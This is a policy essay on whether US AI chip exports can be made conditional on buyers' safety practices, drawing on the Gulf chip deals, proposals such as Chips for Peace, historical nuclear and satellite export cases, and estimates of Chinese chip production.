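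In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed something similar for foreign customers of American clouds. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses and payment details and find out who ultimately owned each account, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication. They would also have had to report any large training run by a foreign customer, including its expected compute and start and end dates. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* adds that the reports would have been due within fifteen days and had to describe how the customer protected the model's weights. The proposal had not become a rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports in January 2025.

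Even if the proposal had worked, Washington would have learned little about safety from it. A provider can see thousands of chips running for weeks without knowing whether anyone tests the resulting model. A developer can spread a training run across several providers, or rent through a company that hides its owner. ChinaTalk also found the proposal's definition of a reportable run too vague to apply. Still, the provider would know that a large run was under way and who was paying for it, and Washington gives up that information if it bars the customer.

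Software supplied with chips can influence a buyer's safety practices even if the buyer has made no safety commitments. An American export package may include AI models and security systems as well as chips, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. An engineer who receives a model with a content filter and a set of standard tests will probably start with those, since replacing them takes work. But the buyer can remove the filter or skip the tests, and nobody checks. Testing tools can also spread without chip sales. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, gives away Inspect, its framework for testing models.

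The threat of losing supply is supposed to make buyers take their other obligations seriously. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* notes that Washington could limit or withdraw licences if a Gulf government broke its terms. The Gulf governments have options too, if they conclude that Washington has broken its side or decide that AI is too important to leave under foreign control. They gain leverage as chips accumulate on their soil, because Washington can threaten only future deliveries. The threat also depends on officials being willing to punish a partner, often over the objections of the American companies that supply it.

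An expiry date removes part of that difficulty. The July rule lets the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 import chips without a licence only until 6 April 2027, unless the Bureau decides otherwise, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). If officials do nothing, the exemption ends. An expiry date could enforce a safety condition in the same way, but the condition attached here is that both companies become American.

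### Proposals to trade chips for safety rules

In his RAND paper *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), Heim treats compute as a point of leverage over how AI spreads and interprets the abandoned Diffusion Rule that way. He and Cullen O'Keefe want buyers of large amounts of compute to accept rules in return, including the incident reports, weight protection and G7 code already described. The Carnegie Endowment mentions two further conditions from the same debate. Operators of new data centres would check their customers' identities to help track dangerous uses of compute, and governments would keep registries of advanced chips to track whether they stayed where they were sold.

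Only part of this package concerns how a developer handles its models. Chip registries prevent smuggling. Customer checks mostly do the same, though they can also reveal who is training something dangerous. Incident reporting and the G7's Hiroshima Process come closest to safety work itself. Under the Hiroshima Process, developers voluntarily pledge to find and reduce risks before and after release, and a licence could make that pledge binding.

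O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, offers a complete institution. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international rules. O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, would have the United States and its democratic allies found a club whose members made three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home, under common standards aimed only at global catastrophes.
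- The countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
- Members would act together to keep outsiders from undercutting the other two commitments, mainly by controlling exports of chips and access to cloud computing.

The second commitment compensates governments for the first, since accepting regulation limits their freedom to attract AI companies with lax laws. O'Keefe suggests offering cheap access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. He warns that a country must not be able to leave the club and keep these benefits. This is a reason to offer access to a model hosted elsewhere, which the club can end, rather than a copy of the weights, which it cannot take back.

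Governments would first identify developers by monitoring the companies that used the most cloud computing. Developers would test frontier models for specific dangerous capabilities before deployment. The club's rules would not apply to models without these capabilities. Models with them could still be deployed if ordinary safeguards made the risk low enough, but the most dangerous models would face tighter restrictions.

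National regulators would apply the common standards, because O'Keefe doesn't expect governments to let an international agency regulate their companies directly. The club would check the regulators by sending its own experts to inspect, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, and by having members review one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Powerful members would add their own intelligence work and diplomatic pressure. A government that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to frontier chips and models.

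In theory, this plan meets the conditions for leverage better than any actual American policy, because members know what they must do, who will check and what they will lose if they don't comply. O'Keefe admits several weaknesses. Chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, and nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at an acceptable cost. Governments may enforce the rules less strictly on national champions, and less strictly still on systems they develop themselves. An independent Chinese chip industry would also seriously weaken the club unless China joined. The plan would therefore give the most leverage over countries without their own chip industries, few of which build frontier models.

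### What the deals required

The real agreements began with Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, the UAE's leading AI company, in April 2024. Most public information about its terms comes from press reports and from CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, which draws on a visit to the country late that year that included interviews with officials and executives and a data centre tour. The next table compares those terms with later American arrangements. Some entries are formal conditions, and others are steps G42 took voluntarily or under American pressure.

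| Arrangement | Diversion and ties to China | Security | Money, ownership and use | Testing or safeguarding models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Strip out Huawei equipment; sell Chinese investments; screen customers | Encryption, outside audits, monitoring, over 100 controls from a US government standard | No use of Microsoft services or AI chips for surveillance; Microsoft's permission before sharing with other governments or militaries | None known; closer checks on customers who train frontier models |
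| Licences for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, November 2025 | Not public | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements", not public | Pressure on the UAE to deliver promised investment | None public |
| H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Screening; list of remote users; no military use | Description of site security; limits on passing on weights | Payment to the US government; sales capped at half the American volume | None |
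| UAE rule, July 2026 | General bans on prohibited users and uses still apply | No new terms | G42 and Core42 to become American or reapply; Emirati investment in US AI infrastructure | None |
| American AI exports programme, 2025–26 | Export-control and end-use safeguards | Cybersecurity design and standards | Fit with the president's export policy | None among the published criteria |

None of the known terms requires a buyer to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a risk framework or report an accident involving AI. Two entries come close. G42 told the CSIS visitors that it paid special attention to customers who trained frontier models, which might help it learn who was building something dangerous. The surveillance ban restricts what G42 does with AI, but not how the models behave. The security terms help protect model weights, which is a safety practice on the definition used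 here, but their main purpose was to keep American technology out of Chinese hands.

The US government has kept some of the terms secret. The Middle East Institute, a think tank, has urged the Commerce Department to publish the requirements for G42 and Humain. Those requirements could include a clause about models, but officials have said nothing to suggest it.

The Microsoft deal shows that conditional supply can change a company's conduct. A G42 representative told the visitors that the company had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, though some of it had already lost much of its value. Microsoft staff said they had watched Huawei equipment being removed. Emirati officials repeatedly said they were willing to break with China on AI because they believed American technology was ahead.

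But the concessions were less complete than they looked. Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese investments had passed to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi fund that the same national security adviser oversees. Another Emirati company, e&, kept working with both Huawei and Microsoft. A safety rule could fail in the same way if a company's testing team satisfied the supplier while another part of the group trained models without following it. The CSIS visitors also could not tell whether ordinary commercial security would stop a determined state.

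The US government later asked for less. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, American companies announced several large projects. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) lists the Stargate UAE campus and a Saudi "AI Zone" planned by Amazon's cloud company and Humain among the main ones. In November the Commerce Department approved 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation after the H200, for G42 and Humain. Just Security notes that the approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the Trump and Witkoff families.

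The July 2026 rule then moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stressed the UAE's promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American infrastructure. Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concession on ties to China or Russia. It suggests that the administration wanted to revive stalled projects and reward the UAE's support in the war with Iran. If that is right, Washington had leverage but used it for goals other than new security commitments.

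The same priorities appear in the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. The government picks groups of American companies that offer complete packages of chips, models and services, and promotes those packages abroad. Chosen groups may get faster licence reviews, introductions to foreign governments and referrals for federal financing, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. The selection criteria apply to the American sellers, so any safety rules that reach the foreign buyer depend on the sellers' contracts. The Commerce Department chose 33 consortia in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The "SI" in the programme's new name stands for "super intelligence".

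Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, object that the government may be approving deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, it would also have little bargaining power, since a buyer has no reason to make concessions for help it does not need.

Pax Silica, a State Department initiative launched in December 2025, brings friendly countries together to secure the AI supply chain. Its August 2026 programme aims to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). O'Keefe's club would tie such trade to domestic safety regulation.

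### What bargaining costs

Attaching conditions takes time. Microsoft and G42 announced their deal in April 2024, and the US government reportedly approved the chips only late that year. The 2025 projects moved even more slowly. The first large approvals came six months after President Trump's visit, and G42, which had asked for 100,000 chips a year, had received only a first batch by July 2026.

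A senior Microsoft representative told the CSIS visitors that Huawei was exploiting the delay "to the extreme" to win back Emirati officials. A G42 executive complained that complying with the extra controls was driving customers to less strict competitors, and wanted Washington to impose the same requirements on companies everywhere.

Governments also resent being ranked. One industry source told the Carnegie Endowment that country-by-country chip allocations would become a "trustometer", a public measure of how much Washington trusts each state. An Emirati official objected to sharing an export category with "our crazy neighbors". This resentment may reduce cooperation on safety. The UAE and India were tentatively taking part in international work on AI safety in 2024, and supporters of wider exports warned that both countries might stop if Washington restricted their access to chips and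 models.

Washington can also misjudge what its leverage is worth. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of trading advanced chips for larger purchases of American soybeans, which would please farmers but use up leverage that could secure something more important. Deciding how much to offer for a safety condition is especially hard, because Washington can't easily measure the condition's value and the other government may not share its worries.

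Vague conditions can also delay cooperation. One Emirati official told the CSIS visitors that American demands were clear for individual companies but not for the country, so his government hesitated to break further with China until it knew what it would get in return. The UAE received its better status in July 2026 anyway, so other governments could conclude that waiting works.

### Keeping foreign developers on American technology

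Nvidia and Trump administration officials make a broader case for supply that does not depend on safety conditions on sales. The more software developers write for the chips they own, the harder it becomes for them to change suppliers, and rival chipmakers lose revenue that would have helped improve their products. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, often made this argument for selling to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, defended the Gulf deals with a similar argument, warning that buyers Washington turned away would go to China. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*, a hostile account, reports that Sacks professed not to understand the objections of China hawks inside the White House.

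Nvidia, Sacks and the administration all have interests in selling. Nvidia earns money on every chip, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026 (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*). Sacks came to the government from venture capital, and the administration treats American market share as a goal in itself. They may still be right about dependence, but sales would serve their interests even if no one's safety practices improved.

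An essay in War on the Rocks argues more generally that whoever moves first in the Gulf will set both the standards and the dependencies there. How firmly a supplier can lock in its customers is uncertain. Microsoft officials told CSIS that chip exports could "lock" the UAE into an American system because changing cloud providers is expensive. CSIS was sceptical, since rich AI companies can hire engineers to get round the problem. Anthropic already ran its models on several providers' clouds, and G42 was building software that would work on different makers' chips. The better G42's software works across chips, the less any one supplier can demand. The Chinese government's reluctance to buy American chips also limits China's dependence on American suppliers.

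Critics reply that even if the dependence is real, it gives a supplier influence only if the supplier is willing to stop supplying. In the worked example from the previous section, China does better by keeping its safety duties only if breaking them carries more than a one-in-four chance of losing the chips. That chance is the probability that Washington catches a violation multiplied by the probability that it then cuts off the chips. If Washington would cut them off in only one case out of three, it would have to catch more than three-quarters of violations. If it would do so in only one case out of five, even catching every violation would not be enough.

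A seller that wants market share has little reason to stop sales, because doing so gives up revenue and sends the customer to the rivals the policy was meant to weaken. If a supplier often threatens to stop, customers prepare for it and become less dependent. Defenders of supply could answer that familiar tools and contacts between engineers also create influence without any threat. These may affect how developers test models when they already want to test them, but they are a poor way to persuade a developer who doesn't.

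Narrow, published rules for stopping and resuming sales might reduce this conflict, since a customer who knows what would end supply has less reason to fear losing it at random. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed allowing chip sales only while total American AI compute is at least ten times China's. Phillips-Robins, who advised the Biden administration's commerce secretary, and Tan would accept a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1 and would sell only chips about as good as China's own. If the United States had 100 units of compute and China had 10, a floor of 8 to 1 would let China have 2.5 more, a 25% increase and enough to keep some of its developers buying American chips.

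Chinese laboratories can't affect that ratio by testing their models more carefully, so the rule gives them no reason to. A safety version of the rule might pause sales to a developer that released a frontier model without publishing its test results, and resume them once it did. It would be easy to check whether the results were published, but harder to check whether the tests were good. The seller would also have to accept the lost sales.

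The supplier can also come to depend on the buyer. The UAE has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States, according to the Federal Register, and an article in Just Security predicts that the July rule will increase Emirati influence over American AI policy. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's plan to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States. If Washington cut off the UAE over a safety violation, it could put at risk money that American developers are counting on.

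## What earlier export denials did to the supplier's influence

The chip controls are four years old and the Gulf agreements are newer, so there has been little time to test either argument. The United States made similar decisions about nuclear and satellite technology decades ago, and their results are known. In most of the nuclear cases, it wanted the buyer to give up nuclear weapons, which is a bigger demand than asking a company to test its AI models but is easier to check.

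### Britain, 1946 to 1958

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain. Britain relied on American loans and soon on American military protection, so Washington had plenty to bargain with. But the act was meant to protect secrets, and it set no conditions that Britain could meet to regain access.

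Britain began its own bomb programme in 1947, tested a bomb in 1952 and exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The next year the United States changed its law and resumed the nuclear cooperation it had banned in 1946. The ban had given Washington no say over whether Britain became a nuclear power. After cooperation resumed, Britain did come to depend on the United States, from which it has bought missiles to carry its warheads since the 1960s.

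The political scientist Nicholas Miller, whose book *Stopping the Bomb* was reviewed by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), describes American policy in those years as lax. The United States rarely threatened countries that wanted the bomb, and it offered Britain and France nuclear help after they had built one. Miller argues that this changed when China's first nuclear test, in 1964, made American officials fear that many other countries would follow.

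### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan faced hostile communist neighbours and doubted that the United States would keep protecting them. Taiwan began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1960s and South Korea around 1970. Each wanted a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plutonium can be used in new fuel or bombs.

France agreed to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant, but the deal collapsed after intense American lobbying, according to Squassoni's *The 1978 Nuclear Nonproliferation Act*. Washington also put pressure on the buyers. South Korea depended on the United States for troops, weapons and power-reactor loans, and Taiwan depended on it for arms, trade and reactor fuel. South Korea gave up the French plant in early 1976. Taiwan promised the same year to stop its reprocessing work, but American officials had to intervene again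 in the late 1970s and forced the closure of a research reactor in 1988.

Neither country has built a nuclear weapon. The United States withheld one sensitive technology from them but kept supplying reactors, fuel and military protection, so both had a great deal to lose. The demand was also specific. Miller (2022) points out in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a small energy programme has little economic reason to reprocess fuel, so an attempt to buy a reprocessing plant attracts the attention of intelligence agencies.

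South Korea and Taiwan both started nuclear weapons programmes despite depending on the United States, but they did so before Congress passed laws in the mid-1970s that made sanctions much more likely. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller concludes from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that a threat can halt a running programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Julia Macdonald, who reviewed his book, suggests instead that Taiwan's leaders may have believed the threats and carried on because they expected the United States to abandon them anyway, or because they thought they could hide the work. Miller accepts that he had few internal documents from the governments under pressure.

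If Macdonald is right, threats alone would not have been enough, because Taiwan also needed a reason to feel safe without the bomb. Miller (2024) says in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* that Washington generally managed its allies' nuclear ambitions by combining coercion with reassurance.

### Miller's evidence on sanctions

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested the effect of American threats on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He also built a data set of American sanctions against nuclear programmes and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. Miller argues that a threat works if it is credible and the target depends on the United States through trade, economic or military aid, or the presence of American troops. Congress passed the main sanctions laws in the mid-1970s, so he could compare the behaviour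 of dependent countries before and after.

American sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes already under way succeeded in only 3 of 22 episodes. But once the sanctions laws were in place, countries dependent on the United States became less likely to start a programme. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a short Brown University profile, nearly a dozen programmes began between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have begun since.

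Miller argues that the success rate was low because governments with much to lose never started nuclear weapons programs, so the sanctions that Washington did impose fell mostly on countries such as North Korea, which had little American trade or aid to lose. Drezner's work on economic threats predicts the same pattern. Matthew Fuhrmann, another of the reviewers, compares this to judging traffic laws, which requires counting the drivers who never speed as well as the speeding tickets.

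The reviewers argue that either of two other developments could explain part of the decline in new nuclear programmes that Miller credits to sanctions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, came into force in 1970, and a few years later the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree common rules. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty already existed. He adds that limits on supply would not explain why new programmes disappeared only among countries with close ties to the United States. His statistical results also hold when he accounts for treaty membership.

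The historian Jayita Sarkar doubts that the American threat was as firm as Miller suggests. Washington tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s, for example, because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Miller acknowledges such exceptions but thinks policy still changed a great deal after 1964.

Andrew Coe argues that generous, conditional rewards should work as well as sanctions. He thinks rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both governments expected to receive them whether or not they complied. The H200 licences have the same weakness because they set no conditions on testing.

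### India and the suppliers who replaced the United States

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply all the enriched uranium for India's Tarapur power reactors for thirty years. In return, India agreed to use only American fuel there, allow inspections of it, use it only for peaceful purposes and not reprocess it without American consent. India later disputed the reprocessing condition.

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a Canadian research reactor that contained American heavy water. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. After a two-year grace period, a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status could buy American nuclear fuel only if it opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspection, including those it had built itself. President Carter hoped that India's new prime minister, Morarji Desai, would agree to these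 inspections. Sarkar (2019) judges in *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* that Carter's visit to India was good publicity but achieved little.

India replied that it would open all its facilities when every other country, including the nuclear powers, did the same. It also argued that a 1978 law could not change a 1963 agreement, as the foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981).

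The dispute peaked in 1980, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American licensing body, refused to approve two shipments totalling 38 tons of fuel and Carter decided to overrule it. A State Department official told reporters that a major reason was that the US wanted closer ties with India during the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980).

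At U.S. Senate (1980) hearings on supplying nuclear fuel to India, witnesses and senators made both of the arguments that people now make about chips. Senator John Glenn, who chaired the hearings, warned that if India got the fuel, the United States would find it extremely difficult to refuse anyone else. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, answered that a refusal would forfeit the American veto over what India did with fuel already delivered, and that the Soviet Union might take over as supplier. The used fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, which India said it would be free to use as it liked if deliveries stopped. Henry Rowen of Stanford University called this fuel a kind of hostage and thought giving in to such a blackmailer was usually a bad idea.

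Congress allowed the sale, but only one of the two shipments arrived. In 1981, American officials suggested that the United States and India end their agreement amicably. In July 1982 they proposed that France supply the fuel on the 1963 terms, as Rao explained in the Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982). France did not object to India reprocessing the fuel, but the two governments argued about post-1993 inspections. French fuel arrived in 1983.

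The reactors never stopped for lack of fuel, according to Squassoni. France supplied them first, then China, then Russia. India did not sign the NPT or open all its facilities to inspection, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. But Christopher's worst fear did not come true, because Washington had helped arrange a replacement supplier within the old agreement. Rao told parliament that India wanted to keep that agreement, parts of which suited it.

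The American rule became more effective once other suppliers adopted it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did so in 1992, fourteen years after the American law, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programmes had shocked its members. France ended its deliveries to Tarapur the next year. Some Indian officials saw this as a ploy to make India sign the NPT, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993).

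India later ran short of uranium and had to operate some reactors far below capacity. Congress waived the rule for India in 2006, just as it was beginning to constrain the country, and approved a cooperation agreement two years later. India opened more of its civilian reactors to inspection but kept its military facilities closed. Because the United States had cut off its fuel before, India also secured American promises to help it build a fuel reserve and find other suppliers if the United States stopped deliveries again.

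### Losing the market

The United States had weakened its position before the 1978 law. Until 1971 it supplied about 90 per cent of the reactors in the Western world and dominated the fuel market. In 1974 its Atomic Energy Commission found that it could not make enough enriched uranium, stopped taking orders and made some existing contracts conditional. Brazil soon turned to West Germany for a complete fuel industry, including the technology to make bomb material. The shortage also reinforced European governments' decision to build their own enrichment plants. The United States lost influence over these customers and gained nothing in return, because it had made no demand of them.

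By 2017 American companies were building only a handful of the more than fifty power reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia had become the leading exporter. Miller's Belfer Center research summary, *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, advises Washington not to insist that buyers formally give up enrichment and reprocessing, because they can go to Russia instead. The UAE, however, made that promise in 2008, citing mainly economic reasons but also international concern about the technology, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States the same year.

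Miller's research also supports the argument that supplying a country lets the supplier see more of what it is doing. A country that buys foreign reactors has to deal with foreign companies and usually accepts inspections, so intelligence agencies tend to notice a weapons programme sooner. Thirty-one countries run nuclear power stations but twelve make fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, which means many buyers also risk losing their electricity if they break the rules. Iraq shows what a supplier can miss. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor to build a bomb, but Iraq went on to acquire enrichment technology largely unnoticed.

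Twenty-eight countries with nuclear energy programmes never pursued weapons between 1945 and 2009, and countries with such programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue the bomb than countries without them. This does not show that supply prevents proliferation, since governments that want a bomb may avoid energy programmes that attract inspectors. Other researchers have found that countries with more nuclear cooperation agreements, or with help on sensitive technology, are more likely to seek or acquire weapons. India, for example, misused what it had received to carry out its 1974 nuclear explosion. Together, the findings favour selling reactors under inspection while withholding the equipment that makes bomb material.

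This division is harder to make with AI chips, because a chip used to answer customers' questions can also help train a dangerous model. There is no clear equivalent of supplying the reactor and refusing the reprocessing plant. Renting out computing power comes closer, because the supplier keeps the equipment.

### Satellites

In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites on its list of military goods, after a congressional inquiry found that American satellite makers had passed missile know-how to China while investigating failed Chinese launches. Foreign satellites with controlled American parts then needed American permission for export. The United States would not let China launch them, and no Chinese concession would have changed that.

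European satellite makers had used American components but could replace most of them. Alcatel designed a satellite without the controlled parts, and China launched several of them from 2005 onwards. American companies' share of the world satellite market fell. Industry groups blamed the rules, but European competitors were improving anyway, so the size of the effect is disputed. The Carnegie Endowment says only that the controls may have helped foreign rivals grow. In 2014 the United States returned most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's less strict list, but it kept the ban on exports to China.

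American chip rules create a similar incentive because they apply to foreign products made with American technology, so a factory or toolmaker can escape American control by removing that technology. But replacing the leading chips and the machines that make them is much harder than replacing satellite parts, and most of the companies that could do it are in countries allied with the United States. The satellite case is therefore a better guide to what might happen over fifteen years than to what buyers can do now.

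### Locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites this case to argue that a country may want even its main rival to be safer. The United States did not need a concession in return, because Americans were also safer if nobody could steal or misuse a Soviet weapon.

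Sharing with China and Pakistan stalled, even though circumstances seemed to favour it. RAND blames a lack of earlier contact between specialists, of the kind the Americans and Soviets had built up over time. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch, which could raise the overall risk. RAND's short commentary covers three cases, so it can't show how much contact is needed or whether contact alone would have been enough.

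AI safety methods raise a stronger version of the Pakistan problem. Training a model on human ratings can teach it to avoid harmful answers or to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking ability can be used to train a model to hack. Research into how models work has sometimes suggested more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips. RAND therefore recommends starting with subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. Americans might also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required some form of it.

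Neither side has to relax export controls for such exchanges. But specialists have to keep meeting, which becomes harder if a dispute over chips ends contact between the two governments.

### What predicts lasting influence

| Case | Could the buyer go elsewhere? | Threat or actual denial | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1946–58 | It built its own bomb | Denial | None | British bomb after six years; cooperation resumed after twelve |
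| South Korea and Taiwan, 1970s–80s | Not for military protection | Threat, plus denial of reprocessing plants | Give up reprocessing and weapons work | Both stopped, Taiwan after repeated pressure |
| India, 1978–2008 | France, then China and Russia | Denial | Open every nuclear facility | India refused; Washington waived the rule |
| Satellites, 1999–2014 | European makers | Denial | None | Rivals removed American parts; Washington loosened the rules |
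| Weapon locks | Not known | Offer to the Soviet Union; no deal with China or Pakistan | None | Shared with one rival out of three |

These are few cases, and Washington treated allies and rivals differently in ways that also affected the results. Still, several conditions recur.

India could refuse for years to open all its nuclear sites to inspection because France, China and Russia sold it fuel. The inspection requirement hurt India only once most suppliers adopted it in 1992. As with nuclear fuel after 1992, a few allied countries control the hardest steps of chip production. But China, the main target of chip controls, has its own chip industry and does not belong to the group that sets the rules. Making chip sales conditional on model safety would also require agreement from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and others, whose governments may not want to enforce the condition.

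South Korea risked losing American military protection as well as a plant. China does not rely on the United States for its defence, so Washington has much less to threaten it with. The Gulf states do rely on American military support, and the UAE has already accepted a strict nuclear condition. Their position is closer to that of South Korea and Taiwan, although their AI developers matter less to global safety than China's.

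Miller found that threats deterred countries from starting but rarely stopped those that had already decided to proceed. Chinese laboratories are already building advanced models, and the United States has already restricted their access to chips, so China's case is more like those of the 22 sanctioned programmes. A threat might have more influence on a country that is still deciding whether to build a large AI industry and what rules to adopt.

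**A specific demand.** Britain could not end the ban by changing its conduct, and neither could China in the satellite case. American officials told South Korea what to give up and could see whether it had. Of the demands proposed for AI, a limit on compute is most like the South Korean one, and a duty to test models carefully is least like it.

A supplier's influence depends partly on how long the buyer can wait. Tarapur needed regular fuel deliveries, so each shipment gave Washington another chance to bargain. Rented computing is like fuel in this way, but installed chips keep running after deliveries stop.

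In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that Washington has made its promises of sanctions relief less credible. It kept sanctions on Iraq after Iraq had dismantled its weapons programmes, backed the overthrow of Libya's leader eight years after he gave his up, and withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran while Iran was complying. Miller recommends that presidents consult Congress more closely and let it vote to reject a deal at the start, so that later politicians are less likely to undo it. The AI Overwatch Act, H.R. 6875, would give Congress a similar power over chip sales to China by letting it block a licence during a review period with a joint resolution of disapproval. But Congress could use that power on every new licence, so a Chinese buyer that had accepted safety rules could still lose later deliveries for reasons unrelated to safety.

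## How dependent Chinese developers remain under the chip controls

No country outside the American alliance sells a chip that could replace Nvidia's, so Chinese AI developers are limited to the chips they can smuggle or rent, those made in Chinese factories, and those their own government lets through customs. India, by contrast, could reject American conditions for years because other countries sold it reactor fuel.

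Chinese developers' need for American chips is the first of the four conditions for leverage. Researchers can use factory output and satellite photographs to estimate how short of compute these developers are, but it is much harder to tell how far the shortage holds back their models.

### What Chinese factories can make

The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce computing power equal to about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, and Nvidia to produce the equivalent of about 23 million. Huawei's output would be under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, because it would make roughly a quarter as many chips and each would do about a seventh as much work. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6 per cent.

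McGuire's figure of 2 per cent for 2026 compares all Chinese production with all American firms' production. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, he put Huawei alone at under 3 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 4 per cent if it made twice as many chips as he expected. He campaigns for tight controls and has an interest in a low estimate, but Epoch AI reached nearly the same result by a different method.

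Even this small output relies on foreign parts. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese companies can't yet make much of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can supply;
- 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier;
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory;
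- 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese memory to use, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Chinese memory makers are expanding, so memory should become less of a constraint towards 2030. The weakness of the chips will then matter more, because export controls prevent SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under the generous assumption that China devotes 18 times as much factory capacity to high-bandwidth memory at the end of that year as at the end of 2026. That would be less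 than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

Satellite photographs offer a partial check on these figures. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used the cooling equipment on its buildings to calculate how much power the computers inside could draw, and estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the site probably uses. They estimate that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

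Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Huawei's Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. This is the top of a range that starts at 36,000, and the estimate is uncertain because nobody can see the chips from above. Even the highest figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2.

### How far Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's

Replacing Nvidia's chips also depends on whether developers can use the alternatives. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI cites this as an example of how far Huawei's programming tools trail Nvidia's.

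Huawei's chips handle answering users' questions more easily than training models. Part of answering a question depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, calculates about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but has similar memory bandwidth.

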